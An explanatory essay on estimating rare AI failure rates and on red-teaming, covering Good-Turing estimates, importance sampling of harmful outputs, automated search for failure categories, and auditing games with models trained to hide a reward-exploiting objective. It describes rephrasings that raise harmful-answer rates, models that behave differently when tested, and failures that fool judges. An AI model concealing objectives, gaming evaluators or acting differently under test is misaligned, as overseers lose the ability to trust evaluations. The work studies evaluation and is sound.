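A clean test record is very weak evidence that a model is free of rare failures. A model that fails once in 100,000 uses will pass 1,000 tests 99% of the time, almost as often as a model that never fails. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves that for any budget of roughly independent tests, there is a harm rate below which no clean result can be informative evidence of safety, however varied the prompts. This theorem applies to a fixed scoring rule. A stricter judge that also flags borderline answers will record more events, which can make a harm common enough to measure.

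### Very low failure rates in aircraft software

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered aircraft software that could have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Software at that limit would fail on average once in ten billion hours. Testers running one copy would wait about 1.14 million years for the first failure, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies. By the rule above, they would need a clean record three times as long to support the claim that the software is this reliable.

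Developers can measure how quickly the failure rate falls as they fix bugs and extrapolate from the trend, but testing may still take impractically long. Butler and Finelli of NASA tried this on data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the developers would have to fix 23 bugs to reach the required rate. But each remaining bug causes failures more rarely than the last, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. For the five other programs in the experiment, that wait ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

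Butler and Finelli found one exception, a system that rarely receives inputs in use but that testers can run quickly. If a system handles one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the testing time falls to 1.3 years. Chatbots are closer to this case than flight control is, because developers can run many conversations at once. However, Butler and Finelli note that someone must also check whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than producing it.

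Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion after considering other kinds of evidence, including backup systems and good engineering practice. Combining the evidence allowed stronger claims, but in some real applications these still fell short of what was needed by several orders of magnitude. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, wrote that cheap computing had since made very extensive simulated testing feasible, so the main doubt was now whether the simulation and the "test oracle" (their term for a checker) could be trusted. They also rejected the fixed numerical limits that other writers had attributed to them, because how much anyone can show depends on the system and the evidence available.

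AI developers can now have an AI judge mark 30,000 conversations at modest cost, so for failure rates around one in 10,000, the number of tests is often no longer the main obstacle. If the judge wrongly flags one correct answer in 1,000, people must review about 30 flagged answers before they can call the record clean, but nobody reviews the failures that the judge passed.

### The chance that the next failure is of a new type

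Testers who have found failures can ask something else, namely whether the next one will be of a type they already know. Suppose they have recorded 1,000 failures and sorted them into types, and 25 of the types appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, puts the probability that the next failure is of a new type at

types seen exactly once / failures recorded = 25/1,000 = 2.5%.

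Statisticians call this probability the missing mass. The formula comes from removing one failure from the record and treating it as the next to arrive. Its type looks new only if it appeared exactly once in the record. If we do this with each of the 1,000 failures in turn, 25 of them look new. Unlike capture–recapture, this method needs only one list of failures. It also requires no guess about how many types exist, but it assumes that the failures arrive independently and that the next one comes from the same source as the rest.

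A probability of 2.5% could come from a few unseen types or from thousands of very rare ones. In 1984, Anne Chao derived a lower bound on their number from the types seen once and the types seen twice. If 10 types appear exactly twice, the bound is

(types seen once)² / (2 × types seen twice) = 25²/(2 × 10) ≈ 31.

In the simplest case, all the rare types are equally common, and each appears λ times on average in a record of this size. By the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events, the number of types seen once is then λ times the number never seen, and the number seen twice is λ/2 times the number seen once. Here 25 types were seen once and 10 were seen twice, so λ/2 is 10/25 = 0.4, λ is 0.8, and about 25/0.8 = 31 types remain unseen. If some types are rarer than others, the true number is higher.

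The true number of unseen types can be far higher than Chao's estimate of 31. Suppose the 25 types seen once came from a pool of 2,500, each responsible for one failure in 100,000. In a record of 1,000 failures, each type has about a 1% chance of appearing, so about 25 appear and about 2,475 do not. Chao's formula would still give 31, provided that the ten types seen twice were more common ones. The missing mass would still be about 2.5%, because it is the combined probability of the unseen types, however many there are.

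*Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example in which researchers asked a language model 15 times which oil producer is a close ally of the United States. The model named Saudi Arabia eight times, Iran and Kuwait twice each, and Russia, Qatar and Iraq once each. Dividing the three answers seen once by the 15 trials gives an estimated missing mass of 20%, close to the 21% that Vipulanandan and colleagues take as the truth. Chao's formula gives 3²/(2 × 2) = 2.25 unseen answers, whereas Vipulanandan and colleagues model the missing 21% as 21 different answers. The sample is also so small that one more or one fewer answer seen once would have changed the 20% estimate to 27% or 13%.

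The same paper describes a formula for how many new types a further batch of failures will contain. If the batch is t times the size of the existing record, the estimate starts with

t × (types seen once) − t² × (types seen twice) + …

For 100 more failures, t is 0.1 and the formula gives 2.5 − 0.1, or about 2.4 new types. The formula becomes unstable when t is above 1, so we can't use a record of 1,000 failures to forecast how many new types will appear in the next 10,000, where t is 10.

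### How accurate the estimate is

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, state a guarantee for the Good–Turing estimate. With probability at least 1 − γ, its error is no more than

1/N + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ)/N),

where N is the number of observations. For 1,000 failures and 95% confidence, this comes to about 16 percentage points. The testers estimated 2.5%, but all they can guarantee is that the missing mass is below about 19%. To guarantee an error of at most one point, they would need about 257,000 recorded failures.

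The guaranteed range is much wider than the usual error because it has to hold for every possible distribution of types. A common approximation for the standard error is √(types seen once + 2 × types seen twice)/N, which here is 0.7 percentage points and gives a range of roughly 1.2% to 3.8%. This range is more useful in practice, but it depends on 25 types seen once and 10 seen twice being typical counts.

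Both calculations also depend on how the failures are sorted into types, which is probably the larger problem. If a careless reviewer puts ten familiar failures into separate new types, the number of types seen once rises to 35 and the estimate to 3.5%. If the reviewer instead merges 15 of the single cases, such as an invented court ruling and an invented statute, into a few broader types, the estimate falls to 1%. The system is the same in both cases, so the estimate's absolute value depends as much on the categories as on the system. Testers can still use the estimate to compare two rounds of testing if the same people sort both by the same rules.

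Kalai and colleagues use the number of items seen once to predict errors before anyone has found them. Some facts, such as the birthdays of little-known people, follow no pattern, so a model can only memorise them. They expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong if 20% of the birthdays in its training text appear exactly once. Post-training can lower this error rate by teaching the model to say that it does not know.

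### Blind-spot mass

Developers can also apply this reasoning to the situations in which they use a system, without waiting for failures. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) defines blind-spot mass as the share of real use that falls in situations with fewer than τ examples in the data. When τ is 1, this is the ordinary missing mass. A higher τ also includes situations that appear in the data too rarely for a model to have learned them well or for testers to have checked them properly.

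Pal and colleagues studied both motion sensors that recognise what a wearer is doing and a public sample of 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis code. With τ set to 5, the blind-spot mass was about 95% in both. They conclude that poor coverage is a general property of machine learning systems, not just of wearable devices.

But the result depends heavily on how finely the situations are divided. In one public dataset of 1,533 five-second recordings, Pal and colleagues first distinguished only 14 activities. Adding the tilt of the sensor gave 44 situations, adding the intensity of movement gave 78, and the blind-spot mass rose each time. The table applies the definition to 1,533 recordings, assuming all situations are equally common.

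| Number of situations | Average recordings in each | Blind-spot mass (τ = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 110 | 0% |
| 78 | 20 | 0% |
| 300 | 5 | 42% |
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 98% |

The blind-spot mass depends on how finely the recordings are divided, so the same recordings can yield almost any figure. Some real situations are more common than others, which raises the blind-spot mass for coarse divisions but does not remove this dependence. Pal and colleagues divided the sensor recordings more finely for the comparison with the hospital data than in their other analyses. The agreement at 95% may reflect that choice as much as any similarity between the wristband and hospital data.

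Pal and colleagues present a Good–Turing method but computed their results by treating each situation's share of the data as its true probability. This gives every unseen situation a probability of zero, so at τ = 1 the blind-spot mass is zero however much is missing. The effect is smaller at higher thresholds. Their figure for τ = 5 is what the Good–Turing formula would give for τ = 4, so 95% is, if anything, slightly too low for the divisions they chose.

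A large blind-spot mass need not mean a high error rate. If B is the blind-spot mass, then

accuracy = (1 − B) × accuracy in well-covered situations + B × accuracy in the rest.

If B is 95% and the model is 95% accurate in the well-covered situations, its overall accuracy is 90% if it gets 90% of the remaining cases right, and 52% if it gets only half of them right. Its accuracy in those cases depends on how well it generalises, and the blind-spot mass gives no information about that. The measure is probably most useful for deciding where to collect more data, by fixing a set of situations and seeing which contribute most to the total, as Pal and colleagues recommend.

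### Sampling from a model that fails more often

The estimates so far are based on failures or situations as they arise, but when developers already know what a failure looks like, they can measure its rate with far fewer than 3/p tests.

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same question can get a safe answer 9,999 times and a harmful one once. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful questions to five open, safety-trained models. When each model gave only its most predictable answer, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B both responded harmfully to 1.6% of the questions. When each question was answered 10,000 times at random, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the questions and Qwen to 63.9%. Even for Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

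That experiment took more than three million answers per model. To get the rates more cheaply, Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, an old technique for rare events. They made an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers much more often, sampled from the copy, and then corrected for the alteration. If p(x) is the probability that the original gives answer x, and q(x) is the probability that the altered copy does, then

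estimated failure rate = average of p(x)/q(x) over all samples, counting safe answers as zero.

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 times, and the copy does so half the time. The copy is about 5,000 times as likely to give each harmful answer, so testers count each one as 1/5,000 of a failure. Among 500 samples from the copy, about 250 are harmful. Together they count as 0.05 failures in 500 samples, which gives an estimated failure rate of one in 10,000 for the original. With 500 samples from the original, the testers would have a 95% chance of seeing no failures.

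To build the copy, Angell and colleagues recorded the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless examples and calculated the average difference. Adding this difference to the activity while the model writes pushes it towards harmful answers. A strong push produces more failures, but they are less like the original model's failures, and the correction factors become erratic. The researchers therefore blended the copy with the original, or switched back to the original after the first few words, and had a program choose the best settings. The estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method also worked for sycophancy and invented facts, each tested on 20 leading questions.

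Each estimate applies to one exact wording. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite the questions in 25 ordinary ways, without trying to trick the model being tested, and the probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. When asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the model Phi-4 gave a harmful answer about once in a million times, but in the worst rewrite, which asked how such beliefs could be "most potently spread", the rate was 19%. A precise figure for one question may not predict how often the model will answer harmfully when thousands of people ask it in their own words. The method also requires access to the model's internal workings, which outside testers often lack, and an AI judge to decide which answers are harmful.

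### Rarer events and closed models

Angell and colleagues need some examples of the failure to build the altered copy, and these may be hard to get when the failure is very rare. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, avoid this by training the copy towards a related signal that is easier to observe. If the failure is an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes data, the signal could be how likely the model is to issue a delete command at all. They tested the method on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, whose probabilities they could establish independently. For one family of events rarer than one in ten million, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. With 128 samples per estimate on the small model GPT-2, 95% of the estimates for events that rare were typically within a factor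 of about 16 of the true probability. The tested events were simple to define, such as whether particular words appear, and the larger of the two models had only 2.6 billion parameters.

Importance sampling can give a wrong estimate with no visible sign. Suppose a model can fail in two ways, each with a probability of one in 20,000, and the altered copy produces almost only the first. The estimate will settle near one in 20,000, half the true rate, and repeated runs will give similar results. In theory, the second failure would occasionally appear with a very large correction factor, but a few hundred samples will almost never include it. Yang and colleagues monitor the correction factors during training but acknowledge that this cannot guarantee coverage of failures that never appear in the samples. They consider a signal that misses part of the failure worse than one that also covers some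 harmless behaviour, because the latter only wastes samples.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare behaviour in models that testers can reach only by sending prompts. They generate random prompts, keep those with the most severe results, make small changes to them, and repeat. If each stage keeps the worst tenth, four stages reach behaviour with a probability of 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000, and no stage has to find anything rarer than one in ten. In tests that included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the method estimated how often models produce extremely long answers with as few as 200 prompts.

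The stages work because length is a matter of degree, so testers can tell which prompts are getting closer. Deleting a database is all or nothing, so there may be no natural measure of how near an agent came to doing it. The prompts were also random strings of word fragments, not things that people type. Eshra and colleagues therefore offer their figures as a common measure for comparing models, not as rates to expect in use.

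### Extrapolating from the most failure-prone queries

If the danger comes mostly from a few unusual queries, a small test will probably not include the worst ones. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict how bad those will be. For each test query, they measure the probability that an answer shows the unwanted behaviour. In a larger set of queries the highest such probability will be higher, and they found that it grows in a regular way. If p is the probability for the worst of n queries, then approximately

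−ln p = C × n^(−k),

where C and k are constants that they estimate from the ten most failure-prone queries in the test.

Suppose the worst of 100 queries produces the behaviour once in 22,000 answers (−ln p = 10), and the worst of 1,000 produces it once in 3,000 (−ln p = 8). Each tenfold increase in queries then multiplies −ln p by 0.8. The worst of 10,000 queries should produce the behaviour about once in 600 answers, the worst of 100,000 once in 170, and the worst of a million once in 60. Even if the developers saw no failures in ordinary testing, they can predict that some user will find a query that fails regularly.

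Jones and colleagues tested this kind of forecast on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used tests with 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% when they went from 900 queries to 90,000. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous kind, because they give developers a false sense of security. This happened in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of only the worst ones.

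The furthest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many queries as the test, and going from a few thousand queries to a billion would be a much larger extrapolation. For most of these experiments, Jones and colleagues also measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because computing the probability of any harmful answer would have taken too much computation. Angell and colleagues estimated the probability of any harmful answer for 30% of their 7,725 rewritten questions and used these estimates to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, with good results. However, they split the rewrites at random, so versions of the same question could appear in both groups, which makes the prediction easier than it would be for unfamiliar questions.

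### Failures outside the sample

All of these calculations assume that the test samples resemble real use. Suppose that 10% of user queries are unlike any in a test of 30,000. The clean record limits the failure rate on the other 90% to one in 10,000, but it sets no limit for the 10%, where the model might always fail. The upper bound on the overall rate is therefore about 10%, a thousand times higher than the record seemed to show, and more tests of the same kind would not bring it below 10%.

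Developers can reduce this gap by drawing test queries from past conversations, though Jones and colleagues note that users find new applications and attackers adapt their queries to the model. The model may also behave differently when tested. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* considers a model that adopts a single strategy whenever it infers that it is being tested. Every test then samples the same strategy, so combining many kinds of tests adds much less information than their number suggests.

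The checker also has to recognise the failure. In the earlier example, testing recorded 1,000 failures, and the estimated chance that the next one would be of a new type was 2.5%. Suppose the same testing produced another 500 failures that reviewers accepted as correct, all of types nobody has ever recognised. A third of the actual failures would then belong to unknown types. The estimate would stay at 2.5% because none of the 500 is in the record, and ten times as much testing with the same reviewers would only make it more precise.

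## Searching for failures by red-teaming

Random testing finds rare failures slowly, because most tests use inputs that the system handles well. Developers can instead search deliberately for inputs that make it fail, which is called red-teaming. *STAR* (2024), a paper on red-teaming language models, follows the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in defining it as "a structured process for probing AI systems and products" to identify harmful capabilities, outputs or threats to infrastructure.

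A red-teaming search has three parts: a way to propose inputs, a judge that recognises failures, and a rule for deciding where to look next. A person who types prompts into a chatbot, reads the replies and follows up on the odd ones does all three. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022) automated the work by having one language model write test questions and a classifier pick out failures in the target model's replies. The method found tens of thousands of failures, including replies that inappropriately sent users to real phone numbers and email addresses.

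The search finds whatever the judge counts as a failure, which may not be what the developers had in mind. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) gives an example in which an automated red-teamer asked Llama 2 how to tell whether a cat is a good friend. The model replied that cats cannot be friends with humans because they are not sentient, and the classifier used as the judge gave this a 99% probability of being toxic. The reply is silly and probably false but not toxic, so the search recorded the wrong kind of failure. The paper also reports that none of its human participants could elicit a reply scoring above 50%, and presents this as a strength of automated search. That evidence is weaker if some of the highest scores went to replies like the one about cats.

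### Paying people to find confident errors

Before language models could write test inputs, people had to propose them. Attenberg and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to submit web pages that a filter for hate speech or adult content would get wrong. Workers earned a token sum for submitting pages and up to 50 cents for each error that trusted reviewers confirmed.

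The first versions did not work well. Workers waited minutes or hours to learn whether they had succeeded, so Attenberg and colleagues showed them the filter's decision immediately. Workers then mostly submitted harmless pages that the filter had blocked, because these were easier to find than hateful pages it had missed. Some submitted random pages and insisted that the filter was wrong about all of them. The researchers then split the task in two, one for each type of error. They also tied the bonus to the filter's confidence, so workers earned the most for finding pages that the filter had misclassified with full confidence.

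In the final version, the hate-speech filter misclassified 27% of the pages that workers submitted, and the adult-content filter misclassified 25%. For comparison, reviewers also checked a sample of pages spread evenly over each filter's confidence scores. Such a sample contains more errors than ordinary traffic, but the error rates were still lower, at 9% for hate speech and 16% for adult content. A quarter of the errors that workers found were objectionable pages that the filter had classified as harmless with 100% confidence, whereas the errors in the sample were mostly borderline cases.

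To check whether these finds were isolated oddities, Attenberg and colleagues trained a new classifier on them. It could distinguish the missed pages from the wrongly blocked ones fairly well, which suggests that the errors followed patterns. But it did poorly on the errors from the sample, and a classifier trained on those errors did poorly on the workers' finds, so the two procedures evidently exposed different weaknesses.

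### Letting an algorithm choose where to look

Lakkaraju and colleagues gave people the simpler job of supplying correct labels for inputs that an algorithm chooses. Their method starts with the inputs that a classifier has confidently assigned to one class, such as all the photographs it labels "cat", and divides them into groups with similar features and similar confidence scores. It then treats choosing among the groups as a multi-armed bandit problem, a standard problem named after a gambler who wants to play the slot machine that pays best but can find it only by trying them all.

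The algorithm first checks one image from each group. After that, it gives each group a score and checks a random image from the group with the highest. In simplified form,

score = share of checked images that were errors + √(2 ln N / n),

where n is the number of images checked in that group and N is the number checked in all groups. The second term is a bonus for groups that the algorithm knows little about. Take the earlier classifier that had seen only black dogs, and suppose that the algorithm has checked ten images from each of three groups.

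| Images labelled "cat" | Errors in 10 checks | Error share | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White dogs | 8 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 1.62 |
| Brown dogs | 5 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 1.32 |
| White cats | 0 | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

The algorithm picks a white dog, asks a person for the true label, updates the scores and repeats. If 15 more checks of white dogs find 12 more errors, the error share for white dogs is still 0.80, but their bonus has shrunk to 0.55 and their score to 1.35. The bonus for brown dogs has grown to 0.87, because N has risen and their n has not. Their score is now 1.37, so the algorithm picks a brown dog next.

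The full method also subtracts a penalty for each check and gives less weight to old results as the number of unchecked images in a group falls. A result from when a group had 60 unchecked images counts half as much once only 30 are left. In the experiment on real photographs, the algorithm checked mostly white chihuahuas until none were left, returned often to brown dogs, and rarely checked white cats. When it could check 20% of the confidently labelled images, it did better than random checks and better than checking the predictions with the lowest confidence. It even did better than two methods that had access to the training data and picked the images least like it.

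Lakkaraju and colleagues say this works only if the errors are concentrated in certain groups and the available features distinguish those groups. Otherwise the algorithm does no better than a blind search. The experiments were favourable to the algorithm because in three of the four datasets the researchers had created the blind spots themselves by removing whole groups from the training data.

### Many errors of the same kind

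A search rewarded for every error it finds will keep finding similar ones. When Bansal and Weld ran the best bandit policy on a classifier trained without any black cats, most of its first five finds were similar tabby cats photographed near a cage. A developer learns very little from another photograph of the same kind. Counting errors also gives no credit for showing how far a blind spot extends, and an error on a very unusual input counts as much as one on an input that will come up constantly.

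Bansal and Weld therefore score the whole set of discovered errors by how much it explains:

usefulness = sum over all inputs of (confidence × similarity to the nearest error found).

Suppose a blind spot contains 100 photographs, the classifier is fully confident about all of them, and the first error found there has an average similarity of 0.8 to the rest. That error scores 80. A second error from the same blind spot might raise the average similarity to 0.85, which adds only 5. An error from a separate blind spot of 20 photographs, also with an average similarity of 0.8, adds 16. The bandit's scoring would have counted each of these three errors as one.

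No algorithm can maximise Bansal and Weld's measure directly without knowing where the errors are. Their method instead estimates how likely each input is to be an error, then checks the input expected to raise the score most. On four datasets it scored 24% to 46% higher than the bandit, and reached 48% to 74% of the score a similar method could achieve if it knew every error in advance. The bandit was not designed to maximise this measure, so the comparison mainly shows that the choice of goal matters, since searching for the most errors leads to different inputs than searching for the most kinds of error.

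These algorithms can choose only among inputs that somebody has already collected. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* has people supply new inputs. An algorithm learns simple rules that approximate the model's confident predictions, and workers try to find examples that contradict the rules.

### Searching for kinds of question

A language model accepts any text, so the number of possible inputs is practically unlimited. Automated searches can adjust the wording of a single prompt until the model fails, but the resulting prompt is often so odd that no ordinary user would type it. In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) searched instead for categories of query, described in plain language, such as queries in Chinese about family roles. If a model often misbehaves across a category, some user will probably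 encounter the problem.

They collected 1.4 million queries from public datasets and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet list ten attributes of each, covering content, tone, style and format. They used this data to train two small models, one to write realistic categories of queries and the other to write queries that fit a given category. To score a category, they generated 16 queries, sent them to the target model, and averaged a reward model's ratings of the replies. Each reward model measured violations of one of 12 principles from Anthropic's constitution for Claude, such as that the assistant should not be sexist.

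Rahn and colleagues tried two methods for choosing which categories to test next. The first uses reinforcement learning to train the category writer to favour high-scoring categories. It leaves the query writer unchanged so that the queries remain natural. The second keeps the five worst exchanges found so far and has Claude describe the attributes their queries share. It then tests versions of the description with some attributes removed, to find out which ones matter, along with a few random categories. Again, it keeps the five worst exchanges.

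Each run sent 102,400 queries to the target model. In all 12 combinations of four models and three principles, both rules found categories that scored much higher than those found by random sampling with the same number of queries. For GPT-4.1 Mini and the principle against advocating AI supremacy, the rules' best categories scored 10.9 and 10.1, compared with 1.5 for random sampling. Reinforcement learning ended with the higher score in seven of the 12 combinations, while the other rule made faster progress when queries were scarce.

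Many of the highest-scoring queries were open requests for bad behaviour, so Rahn and colleagues added a filter that gave such queries the lowest possible score. They then found more surprising failures. Claude Opus 4.1 often suggested felonies, such as staging accidents for insurance money, when asked for business ideas in the grey market for cars, which is unofficial but legal. Claude Sonnet 4 described memories of a childhood in China when asked for an essay about the Spring Festival. Llama-3.1-8B tended to predict that AI would rule humanity when asked about the distant future. The researchers found this far more likely when the query was in Chinese and asked for a sequential list, a combination few testers would have thought to try.

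The scores are harder to interpret than the examples. The reward models learned from an AI judge's comparisons of synthetic replies, and their ratings have no natural unit. A rise from 1.5 to 10.9 shows that the search is much better than chance at finding replies that the reward model rates badly, but not what share of those replies a person would call a violation. Even within a bad category, some replies are fine. When asked for essential prison survival items, GPT-4.1 Mini recommended improvised blades and lockpicks in one reply, and mental resilience and trustworthy relationships in another.

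### Questions with answers that can be checked

*PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes the judge's verdicts more reliable by searching only for questions with a definite answer. GPT-5.2 writes new questions based on existing benchmark questions, establishes the correct answers using web searches and Python programs, and compares the target model's answers with them. The search can move to a new topic or try small variations on an earlier question. It chooses by adding a bonus for rarely tried options to the failure rate so far, which is nearly the same formula as the bandit's.

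Across 12 target models and five starting benchmarks, the targets got between 31% and 90% of the generated questions wrong. A test case cost less than ten cents. Huang and colleagues report that human reviewers confirmed that the questions were good and the automatic marking was reliable.

To turn several hundred wrong answers into a list of failure modes, the system first has GPT-5.2 describe how each answer went wrong. It then groups the failures by question and description together, because grouping by question alone would mostly sort them by topic. For each group, a language model reads a few typical failures, a few at the edge of the group, and the most similar questions that the target answered correctly. The correct answers help it describe where the weakness stops. Without them, it might report that a target is bad at arithmetic when the target fails only at one kind of unit conversion.

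For Llama-3.1-8B, this procedure sorted about 240 failures from existing benchmarks into four groups, and about the same number from the search into 19. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it produced two groups from the benchmarks and 11 from the search. The search seems to find more varied failures, but part of the increase may come from its instructions to seek out new topics, since the grouping still depends partly on what a question is about. In the five models for which Huang and colleagues give a figure, 32% to 51% of the cases fitted no group. Some of these may be one-off mistakes or flawed questions, and others may be the first examples of a rarer failure mode.

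Established answers also let the search catch some convincing errors, because a fluent wrong answer fails if a program has computed the right one. However, GPT-5.2 writes the questions, helps establish the answers and marks the results. If it shares a misconception with the target, and neither the web search nor the program corrects it, the target's wrong answer will match the reference and pass. Restricting the search to checkable questions also excludes flattery, bad advice and most of what Rahn and colleagues looked for.

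### Finding what the benchmarks leave out

Searches that start from benchmarks or public queries may inherit their omissions. Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, looked for such omissions with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many thousands of features. Ideally, each feature becomes active when the model processes one recognisable concept, and an automated procedure gives it a label. The researchers ran a model on a benchmark and calculated, for each concept,

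coverage = activity of this concept / average activity of all concepts.

A concept with coverage of 1 gets average attention. If a concept's coverage is nearly zero across a whole set of benchmarks, that set doesn't test it.

For Llama-3.1-8B, ten common benchmarks together missed 314 concepts, about 1% of the total. These included legal concepts, such as regulatory compliance, and several about the assistant itself, such as explaining its limitations or why it needs more information. Individual benchmarks had larger gaps. A test of reasoning from exam questions did not cover the objective assessment of evidence, and SWE-Bench, a widely used programming benchmark, hardly covered compilers or computer security. The SWE-Bench gap is easy to confirm, because none of the benchmark's 12 software projects is a compiler or a security tool.

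The calculation requires little computation beyond running the benchmarks, and the scores barely changed when the researchers repeatedly dropped a random fifth of the questions. With another model's autoencoder, the broad themes were similar, but the individual concepts did not match one to one. The concept labels can also be misleading. One concept in Llama, which processes only text, was labeled as adjusting the contrast of images but responded to editing scripts and tutorials.

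A missing concept only suggests where to look for failures. Somebody still has to do the other two parts of the search, writing the questions and judging the answers. The method also cannot reveal a concept that the model does not represent at all. Bohacek and colleagues use the same features to find concepts on which a model scores badly, such as politely declining a request, but they warn that a low score may only mean that the concept tends to appear in difficult questions.

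### Which errors a search can reach

Red-teaming works best on unsampled errors. A judge could recognise the white chihuahuas, the missed hate speech and the Chinese timelines as failures once somebody had produced the input, and a directed search found them with far fewer tests than random sampling would have needed. What a search can find still depends on where its inputs come from. Rahn and colleagues used only the first message of each conversation in public datasets, so their search would not find failures that develop over a long exchange or arise from uses of the model that are missing from those datasets.

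A search finds an unlisted error only if the judge recognises it as wrong. Claude's invented childhood was a surprise, but one of the 12 principles already covered claims to a human life history. None of the 12 would have flagged the goblins that spread through ChatGPT's answers, however many queries the search had used. A person reading the transcripts might have noticed them, which is a reason for people to read a search's ordinary results as well as its highest-scoring ones. *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023) comes closer to searching without a fixed list. The testers began with little idea of what failure would look like, examined a range of the model's outputs, and only then built a classifier for the problems they saw. The paper did not test the case where testers have no prior notion of the failures, which matters most for unknown failure modes.

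Errors that convince the judge are the hardest to find, because the search learns from that judge's verdicts. Suppose a model fails on 20% of the queries in one category, and the judge catches every failure. In another category the model fails on 60%, but the judge misses nine failures out of ten. The search records failure rates of 20% and 6%, so it uses its remaining queries on the first category. Random sampling would have kept testing the second, where an expert might later have re-marked the answers. The more closely a search follows its judge, the faster it will abandon the areas where the judge is weak. Only a better judge can prevent this, such as the programs and web searches that establish the answers in Huang and colleagues' system.

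### Why a search's success rate is not a failure rate

In Attenberg and colleagues' study, workers submitted web pages that they expected the hate-speech filter to misclassify, and the filter was wrong about 27% of them. Its error rate across all web pages can't be inferred from this figure, because the workers selected pages likely to fool it and hate speech makes up less than 0.1% of pages. The figure depends as much on how good the workers were at finding errors as on how many errors there were to find.

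The error rate found by red-teaming depends on the search method as well as the model. Huang and colleagues compared their method with two earlier automated ones by testing Llama-3.1-8B with all three. Each method started from the same programming benchmark and used GPT-5.2 to write the questions, but the model's error rate was 38% with one earlier method, 46% with the other and 90% with theirs. A developer can therefore conclude that a new model is worse than its predecessor from a red team's higher success rate only if the search was the same and had equal time to adapt to both models.

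To turn a search result into a rate in use, developers need to know how often the inputs occur:

rate in use = sum over all categories of (share of real queries × failure rate in that category).

Suppose one real query in a million belongs to a category that Rahn and colleagues' method has found, and the model misbehaves on half of them. That is one failure in two million queries, or 500 a day for a chatbot that receives a billion queries a day. Developers can estimate how common the category is from records of real conversations. They should also measure the failure rate again on real queries, because the generated ones may differ. These should be fresh samples, because a search that keeps the worst of thousands of categories will tend to pick some that scored badly by chance. Adding up the failures from each category gives only a lower limit on the total, because it leaves out categories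 that developers haven't searched. Importance sampling can estimate a rate from deliberately skewed samples because it has a correction factor for every answer, but red teams have no such factor for the prompts they think of.

It is equally hard to infer a failure rate from a search that finds nothing. The rule that n clean tests give an upper bound of 3/n on the failure rate applies only to inputs drawn at random from actual use, so 102,400 unsuccessful attacks do not show that a model fails on fewer than three queries in 100,000. They are reassuring only if the search would probably have found the failure if it existed. Developers can test a search method by training a model to have a particular failure, then giving the model to a red team that does not know what to look for.

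## Testing auditors on models with planted behaviours

In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden behaviour, and a second team, the auditors, has to work out what the behaviour is without any description of it. Because the first team knows the answer, it can count what the auditors missed, which nobody can do after an alignment audit (an open-ended investigation for hidden or unintended behaviour) of an ordinary model.

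### The first games

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues introduced the method for language models in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave a model the objective of exploiting a reward model's 52 biases and trained it to conceal this. Three of the four teams of human auditors discovered the objective. Kocher, West and colleagues estimated the effort involved at tens of researcher-hours in *Diff Mining* (2026).

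People can play each auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In July 2025 Anthropic therefore gave the same model to an AI agent that could chat with it, search its training data and use tools that read its internal activity. Single runs found the planted objective 13% of the time. The agents tended to fixate on their first idea, and pooling findings from many parallel runs raised the rate to 42%. Anthropic had used this game while developing the agent, so the agent may do worse on others.

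A second agent had the easier job of writing a test for a behaviour that researchers had already described. In 88% of runs, its test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The two agents worked on different models, so their results are not strictly comparable, but the difference suggests that most of the difficulty is in working out what to test for.

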